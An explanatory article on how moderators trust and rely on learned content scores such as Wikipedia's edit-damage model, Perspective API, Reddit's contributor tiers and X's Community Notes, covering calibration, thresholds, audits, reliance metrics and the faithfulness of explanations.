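# Moderators' trust in content scores they cannot inspect, and what explanation and transparency do to it

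## What a learned content score is and what moderators do with it

Content moderation is deciding whether what people post on a website stays up, comes down or reaches a wider audience. On many large sites, a machine-learning model helps sort this content by giving each post, edit, note or account a learned score, which is a number or a tier. The model learns how to compute the score from past human behaviour, such as votes, removals or labels. A moderator is anyone, paid or volunteer, who decides what happens to the content.

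Moderators use scores because there is too much content to check by hand. People save about 290,000 edits a day across Wikipedia's language editions. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), who describe a scoring service for those edits in *ORES*, calculated that volunteers checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours to review one day's edits. A reasonably good vandalism model lets them skip 90% of the edits and still see almost all of the blatant vandalism.

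### One edit and its score

Suppose a patroller on English Wikipedia, a volunteer who checks recent edits for vandalism, sees an edit with a score of 0.35. The score is a model's estimate of the probability that the edit is damaging. The software has flagged the edit, or visibly marked it, because the score is above the threshold at which the system acts, here about 0.3. Should the patroller undo the edit?

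An edit scored 0.35 probably has less than a 35% chance of being damaging. Halfaker and Geiger give the model's error rates at a threshold of 0.299. Out of 1,000 edits, it would flag about 120, of which roughly 26 are damaging, and miss about 9 other damaging edits. Precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, is therefore 0.215, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that are flagged, is 0.751. If the model had score calibration, about 35% of edits scored 0.35 would be damaging, and likewise for every other score. At least 29.9% of the edits scored 0.299 or more would then be damaging, but the actual share is 21.5%. That group also includes edits scored 0.9, so the rate near 0.35 is presumably even lower.

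Changing the threshold changes the mix of errors. In a test set of 19,445 edits, people had labelled 743 as damaging. The model's own yes-or-no prediction flagged 412 of these, a recall of 55%, but it also flagged 713 harmless edits, so only about a third of the edits it flagged were damaging. Lowering the threshold to 0.299 raises recall to 75% but reduces precision.

Besides error rates, the patroller would want to know what the people who supplied the labels meant by "damaging" and what information the model lacked. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators about the queue in which they review reported and filtered posts. More than 84% at least sometimes leave the queue mid-review to look for context: the surrounding thread, the user's history, and what other moderators did before. A model that scores a comment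 from its text alone uses none of this context.

### Four kinds of score, and what each one predicts

The patroller's 0.35 comes from a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes and reports a probability for each. The best-known classifier for comments is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw plans to close it on December 31, 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the raters who labelled the training comments used a looser standard, under which a comment was toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave.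 Jigsaw also scaled the scores against a collection of comments that was half toxic. Few real forums have that mix, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments are toxic.

Perspective predicts, roughly, whether a rater would have called a sentence toxic on seeing it alone. A polite spoiler would presumably score near zero, even though it breaks the rules of many television forums. Perspective also commonly gives high scores to acceptable comments. For example, Discourse, which makes forum software, says in the notes to its Perspective plugin that the standard toxicity model, at the default threshold, flags an affectionate "love you man" with a swear word in it, though a separate model for severe toxicity does not.

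The meaning of a Wikipedia edit score depends on what the classifier was trained to predict. For the "damaging" model, volunteers judged whether sampled edits were damaging, without seeing the editor's name. They judged separately whether the editor had acted in good faith, because patrollers treat a clumsy newcomer very differently from a vandal. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) trained a newer model without such labels, using six months of edits in 47 languages to predict whether another editor will revert (undo) an edit. Reverts are plentiful and easy to collect, but editors also revert good edits. In an edit war, where two sides keep undoing each other's changes, about half of the reverted edits are good-faith attempts to remove vandalism, and the developers filtered these sequences out of the training data as best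 they could. Bad edits that nobody noticed remain in the data as examples of acceptable ones.

A latent-factor score comes from users' ratings. On X, users write short corrections called Community Notes, and other users rate them as helpful or not. A latent-factor model explains these ratings by giving each rater and each note a position on one or more axes, which it learns from the ratings alone. Agreement that comes from sharing a side counts for little, and the remainder is a score for how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X shows a note publicly when that score reaches 0.4. Because the model is fitted to ratings rather than accuracy, X can withhold an accurate note that one camp dislikes or show a wrong one that pleases everyone.

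Some scores rate accounts rather than individual posts. Reddit's Contributor Quality Score puts each user in one of five tiers, from "Highest" to "Lowest". According to Postpone's *Understanding Reddit’s Contributor Quality Score (CQS)*, Reddit opened it to all moderator teams in September 2023 to catch spammers and trolls whom simple checks on account age and past votes miss. A moderator can have software hold back everything from users in the lowest tier. It is hard to tell from outside which past behaviour Reddit fitted the tiers to, because the official help page lists only their names, according to KeyMentions' *What is CQS?*. Whatever that behaviour is, the score reflects how an account has behaved in general, so a user in any tier can still write a post that follows the rules or one that breaks them.

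The newest kind is a large language model's judgement of whether a post breaks a written rule. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes one example, Reddit's Rules Hub. Moderators write a rule in ordinary language, and the model returns a judgement on whether a post goes against its "intent". Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities and has made it available to newly created ones, but does not yet consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Discourse staff likewise advise forums that used Perspective to move to language-model triage. Of the four kinds, this one comes closest to answering the moderator's question, because the community's own rule is part of the input. But developers train such models on huge quantities of general text and then on people's judgements of their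 answers, so a model's interpretation of "no low-effort posts" may differ from the one a particular community has reached over ten years of arguing about it.

### Why a moderator cannot see inside a score

Secrecy, complexity or a lack of names for the model's parts may prevent a moderator from learning how a score was produced. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others.

Secrecy is the owner's choice, and Reddit has an understandable motive for saying little about its tiers, since spammers would use the details to climb out of the lowest one. Perspective was partly secret. Jigsaw published documentation and advice on thresholds, but it did not document who the raters were, and it retrained the model without a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers ran a standard collection of text prompts through a later version, about 10,000 prompts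 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. A forum that kept the same threshold could therefore have begun to flag different posts without anyone there deciding to. The remedy for secrecy is transparency, which means disclosure about the system as a whole: its code, data, error rates, purpose and thresholds.

A model can be too complex to understand even when its workings are public. The revert-prediction model of Trokhymovych and colleagues is open source, and their paper describes in detail how they built it, but nobody could follow its calculations by eye. It uses four language models, tuned separately on inserted text, removed text, changed text and page titles. The software pools the numbers they produce and passes them, with facts about the edit, to a classifier made of thousands of small decision trees. The model therefore has low interpretability, which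 is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from input to score. The remedy for low interpretability is a simpler model or an explanation, which is information shown with a single score about why the item received it.

Halfaker and Geiger's service can provide a limited explanation of a score, because anyone can change one input and request the score again. For one edit, the predicted probability of damage was 6.1% with the editor entered as registered and 8.8% as unregistered. This comparison gives a patroller useful information about how the model treats anonymous editors but doesn't explain the rest of the model.

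Community Notes poses a different problem. X publishes the code and the ratings, and the model's core formula fits on one line, but the model does not label its axes. It may place a rater at −0.6 on an axis without indicating whether that axis runs from left to right or from credulous to suspicious. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model with two axes, identified one as left/right politics and interpreted the other as trust in institutions. More disclosure would not have settled those labels, because someone has to propose a label and then check it against evidence that was not used to choose it.

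This division differs a little from a well-known one in Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, which also begins with deliberate secrecy. Burrell's next item, according to Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019), is technical illiteracy, because reading code is a specialised skill. This may well be what stops a volunteer who moderates a gardening forum from understanding a score, and publishing the code helps that person only if somebody else reads it and reports what they find.

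Explanation and transparency can each exist without the other. Reddit could tell a moderator that an account is in the lowest tier because its owner never verified an email address, and still keep the model secret. A site could also publish all its code but show moderators only a number, with no explanation. Wikimedia's *machine assistance* guide for designers bases the amount of disclosure on what depends on the output and how much harm an error could do, and it warns against hiding uncertainty when that affects trust or decisions.

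### Where a score enters the work

The mildest use of a score is to sort a queue so that a volunteer who stops after an hour has at least seen the most suspicious edits. Colouring an item is a slightly stronger use, because the mark stays in view while the moderator reads.

Filtering for review narrows what the moderator looks at, but it works differently on Wikipedia and Reddit. A Wikipedia patroller who filters recent changes sees only the edits above a chosen score, while the rest stay live on the site. MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* describes several settings for the same property and warns that greater accuracy involves a tradeoff. On Reddit, a filtered post is hidden until a moderator releases it, and the review queue is the only place where moderators can systematically find it. If nobody looks, a wrong score leaves vandalism in a Wikipedia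 article or keeps a Reddit post hidden when its author did nothing wrong.

Automatic removal acts before any person reviews the content. Wikipedia's Automoderator undoes any edit whose predicted probability of being reverted exceeds a threshold set by each language community. Chris Albon, who worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, recalls a threshold of about 0.985 on Turkish Wikipedia. The threshold for flagging an edit to patrollers can be much lower, at 0.3, mostly because patrollers can catch the model's mistakes before anything is reverted, although the two numbers come from different models and are not strictly comparable. Halfaker and Geiger let developers request thresholds by specifying the precision or recall they need. A bot that reverts edits on its own might need the highest recall available at a precision of at least 0.9, while a tool for human patrollers might need the shortest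 review list with a recall of at least 0.75.

Research on how far people go along with the score distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a person's belief that the score will serve their purpose, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows, ignores or overrules the score. A patroller may distrust the damage model and still rely on it by reviewing only the edits it flags, because there is no other way to get through the day's edits.

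Appropriate reliance means following the score when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following a wrong score is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Whether reliance is appropriate depends largely on what the moderator takes a flag to mean. The flag at 0.3 is a good suggestion to look at an edit, but a patroller who took it as a suggestion to revert would undo 94 harmless edits for every 26 damaging ones.

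When removal is automatic, someone decides to rely on the score only once, when setting the threshold. Lo and Walton (2024) report in *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development* that the tool's developers therefore gave editors a spreadsheet to compare their own judgements with the tool's before their wiki adopted it. ToxMod, a commercial moderation system, offers its customers a chart for the same purpose. Modulate's *Automation Settings* page plots "accuracy" at each possible threshold, defined as the number of clips on which a moderator took action divided by the number that moderators reviewed. This is precision, with the moderators' decisions treated as correct. If those moderators could see the score and tended to go along with it, their over-reliance would raise the figure and make a lower threshold for automatic action look safe.

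## Theory: when relying on an uninspectable score is justified

Long before websites scored posts, people had to decide how far to rely on machines they could not inspect. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed how pilots, ship crews and factory operators make that decision, and found that they sometimes rely on machines too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

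Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They call a correct overall level of trust "calibration", which here describes a person's trust, not a model's scores. Even calibrated trust can be too coarse. Suppose a damage model is very good at spotting obscenities and poor at spotting a falsified date of birth. A patroller who trusts it moderately on every edit may have the right level of trust on average but trust it too much on dates and too little on obscenities.

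According to Lee and See, trust can be based on information about how well a system has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A moderator who cannot inspect a score lacks most of the information about how the system works, but can still, at least in principle, know its track record and purpose. The dispute is over whether these are enough to justify relying on the score.

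### Warranted trust

Trust can match a system's ability by luck, so *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) looks at what causes the trust. It calls a stated behaviour that people expect of a model a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust. The test is whether the person's trust would fall if the model were made worse at keeping the contract. If a moderator trusts an accurate score because its dashboard looks professional, the trust is unwarranted, since the dashboard would look just as good if the accuracy collapsed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that warranted trust is mostly appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted.

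The basis for trust matters when a model changes unannounced, as Perspective did. A forum that checked a sample of flagged comments every month would have had a fair chance of noticing the change, while one that trusted Perspective because of Google's name had no reason to revise its opinion afterwards.

Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit. A moderator can check whether "at least three-quarters of the posts it flags here break rule 4", but "detects toxicity" is too vague for anyone to tell when the model has broken it. They also show that overall accuracy can be the wrong measure. In their example, a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation reveals which kinds of case it tends to get right. A user can then rely on it in those cases, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. They note that calibrated probabilities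 can have the same effect. A moderator can read a probability without inspecting the model.

Warranted trust may come from a model's reasoning or from its behaviour. Reasoning warrants trust in fewer cases than it might seem, because the user has to understand the model's true reasoning and also have some idea of what good reasoning on the task would be. Someone who knows nothing about a subject gains little from reading even a small decision tree about it. Trust based on behaviour is like trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. People who trust a model this way are trusting the evaluation of its behaviour, which may be an expert's opinion, the model's record in use or a set of test cases.

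### The argument for inspectable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on the second route alone. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People tolerate black boxes largely because they assume a model has to be complicated to be accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tidy records with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests.

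The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

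Inspection also lets people combine a score with what they know from elsewhere. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know the score omits it. Moderators can make the opposite mistake and count a factor twice. Most of the Reddit moderators whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed look up context such as a user's history. If the score already reflects that history, a moderator who then holds it against the user is double-counting it.

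Another of Rudin's examples suggests that good results may not be enough. A neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of equipment rather than anything about the patient's lungs or bones. The network would probably still have done well on more images from the same hospitals, but the shortcut would stop working when a hospital bought new machines.

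Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would oblige organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. How much of moderation the proposal covers depends on where interpretable models can match black boxes. Reddit's account tiers look like a good candidate, since simple models do well on tidy data such as account records. Raw comments are much harder, which is presumably why Wikipedia's revert model uses four language models. The stakes also vary. Holding a comment for an hour is much less serious than refusing someone parole, but a permanent ban may deprive a person of an audience or an income.

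### The reply from reliability

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues for computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. The justification doesn't have to come from inside the model. *Grounds for trust* (2019) had earlier made this argument about computer simulations, which can also be too long and complicated for a person to follow.

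The reply is right that seeing how a model works does not establish that it is accurate, a point advocates of inspection can overlook. Rudin's own case for the three rules rests on their measured error rates in Broward County. Without those figures, a reader could understand the rules but would have no evidence that they predict accurately.

A model is reliable only on some kinds of cases, and the moderator has to know which. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, of which 800 break the rules. Of the 900 in standard English, 756 are violations, or 84%. Of the 100 in a regional slang, only 44 are. The overall figure of 80% is accurate, but a moderator who knows only that figure can't tell that the software is wrong about most of the slang posts it flags. Anyone who thought to test those posts separately would find this without seeing the model, so inspection helps mainly by suggesting what to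 test.

Results can justify relying on a score for the kinds of post and the period that someone has checked. They justify a belief about how likely a post is to break the rules, but that belief doesn't settle what to do about the post. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), summarising a paper on the same theory, says that trusting an output may not be enough to justify acting on it. Whether to act also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

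### When a probability justifies removal

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly removing a harmless post and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning a violation that stays up. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. Leaving it up costs *p* × *M*. Removal is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

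*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong removal is three times as bad as a miss, removal is justified when the probability of a violation is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. For a credible death threat, a miss might be nine times as bad as a wrong removal, so a probability above 0.1 is enough.

Most sites can also ask a moderator to review a post. Suppose that a wrongful removal still counts as a loss of 3 and a miss as a loss of 1, and that a review counts as 0.2 and always gives the right answer. Leaving the post up then has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.2. Removing it automatically has the lowest only when 3 × (1 − *p*) is less than 0.2, which means *p* above about 0.93. Posts in between should go to a moderator. The same reasoning supports Wikipedia's much lower threshold for showing edits to patrollers than for reverting them automatically.

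The rule applies to probabilities, but the moderator has only a score. Suppose that only half of the posts scored 0.8 are violations. A site that removes 100 of them because 0.8 is above 0.75 makes 50 wrong removals, for a total loss of 150. Leaving all 100 up would have meant a loss of 50. This error can occur even when the model is excellent at ranking posts from least to most suspicious. To avoid it, the site needs to calibrate the scores or use labelled posts to build a table of how often posts at each score break the rules. If the share of violations reaches 75% only at a score of 0.9, the threshold should be 0.9.

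Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a collection of comments, half of which were toxic, so the scores can greatly overstate the chance of toxicity on a forum where toxic comments are rarer. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that collection were toxic, or four toxic comments for every harmless one. On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, there are 19 harmless comments for every toxic one. If the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, there are now four toxic comments for every 19 harmless ones at a score of 0.8, so only about 17% of the comments with that score are toxic.

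### An audit that never opens the model

Moderators can estimate these shares themselves by drawing 200 flagged and 300 unflagged posts at random from the past month, shuffling them together, hiding the scores and judging each post against the written rule.

Suppose that 160 of the 200 flagged posts turn out to be violations. The estimated precision is then 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85% to allow for sampling error. Suppose also that none of the 300 unflagged posts is a violation. If 1% of all unflagged posts were violations, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the miss rate among unflagged posts is probably below about 1%.

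Even with that result, the software may be missing many violations. On a site with 100,000 posts a month, of which the software flags 2,000, about 1,600 flagged posts are violations. Up to 1% of the other 98,000 posts, or 980, could also be violations. The software may therefore be catching anywhere from 62% of violations (1,600 out of 2,580) to all of them, and the audit cannot narrow that range. Where violations are rare, estimating recall precisely takes a much larger sample of unflagged posts.

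Precision of 80% also doesn't show that the threshold is right, even though it is above the 75% that the 3 to 1 ratio requires. As with the Wikipedia edit scored 0.35, posts just above the threshold are usually more doubtful than the average flagged post. Suppose 100 of the sampled posts scored above 0.9 and 92 of them were violations, while only 68 of the other 100 were. Removing the lower-scoring group would do 96 units of harm, from 32 wrong removals at 3 units each, while leaving it up would do 68. The site would do better to remove only the higher-scoring group automatically and have people review the rest. This conclusion is tentative because the interval for 68 out of 100 runs from about 58% to 76%, which includes the required 75%.

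### How the audit can mislead

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Jacovi and colleagues list the other assumptions behind a check on results: that the labels are correct, the sample is representative, the content does not change much afterwards, and the measure used represents the contract.

Content changes all the time, so last month's 80% may no longer hold once a new insult spreads, an election begins, or a spam campaign arrives from a country where the forum had no users. Users who work out what earns a good score can cause such a shift on purpose. Shortcuts like the word "portable" make this worse because they let a model pass every test until circumstances change. A small audit every month is therefore more useful than a large one at launch, and a retrained model needs a new audit, whatever the old one found.

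Labeling errors are harder to notice if the auditors can see the flags, which is also the risk with ToxMod's accuracy chart. Suppose only 120 of the 200 flagged posts are violations, but the auditors go along with the flags on half of the 80 harmless posts. They will record 160 violations, which gives the same 80% precision and the same reassuring interval, although the true precision is 60%. Hiding the scores and mixing in unflagged posts prevents this, as long as the auditors have not already seen the posts in their ordinary work.

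A score can also affect which posts get labeled. If patrollers look only at flagged edits, nobody reverts the damaging edits that the model failed to flag. The training data then treats those edits as acceptable, and a check against the revert record counts them as correct predictions. As a result, the model appears more accurate the more patrollers rely on its flags. Only reviewing a random sample of unflagged edits can correct for this, so the 300 unflagged posts are as important to the audit as the 200 flagged ones.

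### Measuring whether moderators rely on a score appropriately

An audit shows how good the score is, but not whether moderators use it well, and asking them how much they trust it is not enough to find out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which questionnaire answers about trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with AI advice.

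Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by asking people to decide alone, then showing them the advice and letting them change their minds. They count only the cases in which the person's first decision and the advice disagreed and one of them was right. They object to simply counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, because that includes cases in which the person already agreed with the advice. If a moderator had already decided to remove a post and the score agrees, nobody can tell whether the moderator relied on it.

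Their relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1. Here is how they work for a moderator who judges 200 posts, assuming that agreement with the score never changes the moderator's mind:

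| First judgement and score | Posts | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 140 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Only the score right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the moderator right | 20 | 12 |
| All posts | 200 | 173 |

The moderator switches to the score's answer on 21 of the 30 posts where only the score was right, so relative AI reliance is 0.70. The moderator keeps their own decision on 12 of the 20 posts where only they were right, so relative self-reliance is 0.60. The more obvious measure, how often the moderator's final decision agrees with correct advice, would be 95% (161 of 170 posts), but on 140 of those 161 posts the score only confirmed the moderator's own view.

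The moderator alone would have been right on 80% of the posts and the score alone on 85%. Together they reach 86.5%. If the moderator had chosen correctly in every disagreement, they would have reached 95%, because both were wrong on the remaining 10 posts. Schemmer and colleagues also propose counting reliance as appropriate overall if the pair does better than either member alone. This pair narrowly meets that standard, despite 17 wrong decisions in 50 disagreements.

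*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The two measures are worth keeping separate because a single combined figure might have shown no change.

Researchers have not settled on these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the older approach and ten used that of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two assessed whether the technology's influence over people was beneficial or harmful. Twenty studies tested lay people or crowd workers, who may behave differently from someone who has moderated the same forum for years. Moderators also usually see the flag before they have formed an opinion,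 so a site would have to run a special test to get their first judgements.

### How much better the moderator could have done

The two ratios do not show how serious each kind of mistake is. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure performance against the best possible with the available information. They define reliance level as the probability of following the advice when it conflicts with the person's own judgement. The moderator above follows the score in 21 + 8 = 29 of the 50 disagreements, so their reliance level is 0.58.

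Suppose the posts and their context always contain enough information to show whether the moderator or the score is right. An ideal decision-maker would then follow the score only in the 30 disagreements where it is right, a reliance level of 0.60. By this definition, the moderator under-relies very slightly. The ideal decision-maker gets 190 posts right. Always following the score, the better of the two simple policies, gets 170. A person's judgement can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions.

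Guo and colleagues split the shortfall by imagining an ideal decision-maker who must follow the score exactly as often as the moderator does. The moderator followed it in 29 disagreements, so the ideal decision-maker follows it in 29 of the 30 where it is right and gets 189 posts right. The post lost by not following the score in the thirtieth is the reliance loss, 5% of the possible gain of 20. This loss is small because the moderator followed the score about as often as an ideal person would. The remaining gap of 16 posts, from 189 down to the moderator's 173, is the discrimination loss, which is 80% of the possible gain and comes from following the score on the wrong posts.

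On these figures, telling the moderator to trust the score more, or less, would achieve almost nothing. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the US law-school admission test. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

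The calculation depends heavily on what information is available. If nothing in a post or its context showed whether the moderator or the score was right, the best policy would be to follow the score in every disagreement, since it is right in 30 of the 50, and the appropriate reliance level would be 1. The moderator's 173 is above the 170 that this policy would give, so something in those posts must have been informative. With real data, nobody knows exactly how informative the posts are, so Guo and colleagues can only put upper and lower bounds on the ideal result. That makes their measure harder to use than the two ratios, but it is a better guide to what needs fixing.

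### Faithful and plausible explanations

A moderator with a large discrimination loss needs help telling right flags from wrong ones, and an explanation might provide it. To help, the explanation should be faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the score. A plausible explanation sounds like a good reason to the person reading it. Plausibility is far easier to achieve than faithfulness, and an explanation can have either without the other.

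Rudin objects to explaining black boxes mainly because the explanations are not faithful. They usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and if the imitation were perfect there would be no need for the original. An imitation can also produce the same outputs from different information. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in the US data, so a simple model might reproduce a re-arrest score quite well with a rule about race, although the original never used race. Highlighting can show which parts of an input a model used without showing how it used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the regions highlighted as evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky are nearly identical to those highlighted as evidence that it shows a flute.

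The most useful explanation for a moderator may be one that is faithful but implausible. If a model flags a friendly message because of one swear word, a faithful explanation points to the swear word, and the moderator can see at once that the flag is wrong. A merely plausible explanation would describe the message as hostile to another user. This would sound like the reasons moderators give for correct removals, making the wrong flag harder to catch. Such explanations can raise acceptance of right and wrong flags alike. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, with no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

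Raees and Papangelis point out that a correct score may come with an incorrect explanation. Even a moderator who reads explanations critically would therefore reject some good flags by rejecting every flag with a bad explanation.

Halfaker and Geiger's service lets users change one input and request a new score, which is also a way to test whether an explanation is faithful. If the explanation for a score of 0.82 is that the post contains a particular word, a moderator can delete the word and score the post again. A score that barely moves is evidence that the explanation was wrong, though other features of the post may also have been enough to produce the score. A language model's written rationale needs a slightly different test. If the rationale is that a post broke the rule on advertising because it linked to a shop, a moderator can replace the link with one to an encyclopedia and see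 whether the verdict changes.

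## Reanalysis of rating data: what a score and its hidden axis measure

Because the code and ratings behind Community Notes are public, researchers can refit the model and take a score apart.

### The model, term by term

The model codes a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then predicts every rating with the same sum:

*predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)*

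The global mean is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept is a person's leniency, positive for someone who finds most notes helpful and negative for someone who rarely does. The note intercept is how helpful raters find the note after the other terms are accounted for, and it is the score that X compares with the publication threshold. The two factors are the positions of the rater and the note on the axis. Their product raises the prediction when both lie on the same side of zero and lowers it when they lie on opposite sides. If the note is at zero, the rater's position has no effect on the prediction.

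X re-estimates all these numbers every hour. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the total at about nine million, for roughly three million notes and 1.5 million raters.

Take a global mean of 0.2 and ten raters with intercepts of 0, nine of them at +1 on the axis and one at −1. They rate two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note factor | 0 | 0.4 |
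| Rating from each rater at +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rating from the rater at −1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average rating | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Intercept of at least 0.40? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average, but only because nine of the ten raters are on its side. With five raters on each side, A would still average 0.70 and B would fall to 0.40. Adding each note's intercept to the global mean gives these same figures, so the intercept estimates how a note would do with a balanced audience, whoever actually rated it.

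### Why one-sided support ends up in the factor

Ratings alone do not always settle how much of a note's popularity belongs in its intercept. If everyone who rated a note is at +1, an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0.4 predict exactly the same ratings. X's software chooses between such solutions by minimising a quantity called the loss:

*loss = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (global mean² + sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)*

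The last two terms are penalties that reduce overfitting to a handful of ratings. The penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors. For the note whose raters are all at +1, raising the predictions by 0.4 through the intercept alone would add 0.15 × 0.4² = 0.024 to the loss, while doing it through the factor alone would add 0.0048. The combination with the smallest total penalty is an intercept of about 0.07 and a factor of about 0.33. The note's score therefore reflects only a sixth of its support, whereas with equal penalties it would reflect half.

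If raters at −1 then like the note too, the factor can no longer explain its popularity, because a positive factor raises the predictions for one side and lowers them for the other. Only a higher intercept fits both sets of ratings.

X's researchers chose the heavier penalty because they thought showing poor notes would damage the community and its reputation. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out that the ratio of five is still arbitrary, and that changing it would change how many notes appear to have support from both sides.

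### What it takes to publish a note

The main thresholds in 2026 are an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Laprevotte lists further conditions, including a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note that meets them all waits briefly in a preview state before the public sees it, and its status can still change until it is two weeks old. Note B would meet the factor threshold but not the intercept threshold. X classes a note as not helpful if its intercept is below −0.05, according to *Auditing the Auditors*.

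These rules apply to the core model. X also runs separate models for particular topics and groups of users, and since late 2025 another scorer has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has initially scored them.

The example of notes A and B treats the intercepts as known, but X has to estimate them, and the penalty pulls every estimate towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no support. If the real ratings of a note exceed what the other terms predict by an average of *r*, and there are *k* of them, its score is roughly:

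*score = r × k / (k + 9)*

Note A's ratings are 0.5 higher than the other terms predict. With ten ratings it would score only 0.26, and it would need 36 to reach 0.40. Passing the threshold therefore depends on the number of ratings as well as the note's quality. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met every core condition except the one on the intercept. About a third of them would have passed with enough further ratings like the ones they already had, but many were unlikely to get them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings that counted after their first day.

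This problem affects notes in small languages most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, against 10.9% of all notes, but Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings instead of 37. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.7%. A low score on a Greek note may show mainly that few people who read Greek have rated it.

Another consequence is that a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a note with a factor of 0.45 is right at the threshold, and a lenient rater at +1 with an intercept of 0.1 calls it helpful. Before counting the note's own intercept, the model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.75 from this person. The actual rating of 1 exceeds that by only 0.25, which lowers the average.

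### What a low score means

Most notes that X withholds are undecided rather than rated not helpful. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes that argued a post was misleading, 12% reached helpful status and only 3% reached not-helpful status. The other 85% stayed undecided because too few people had rated them or because the two sides disagreed.

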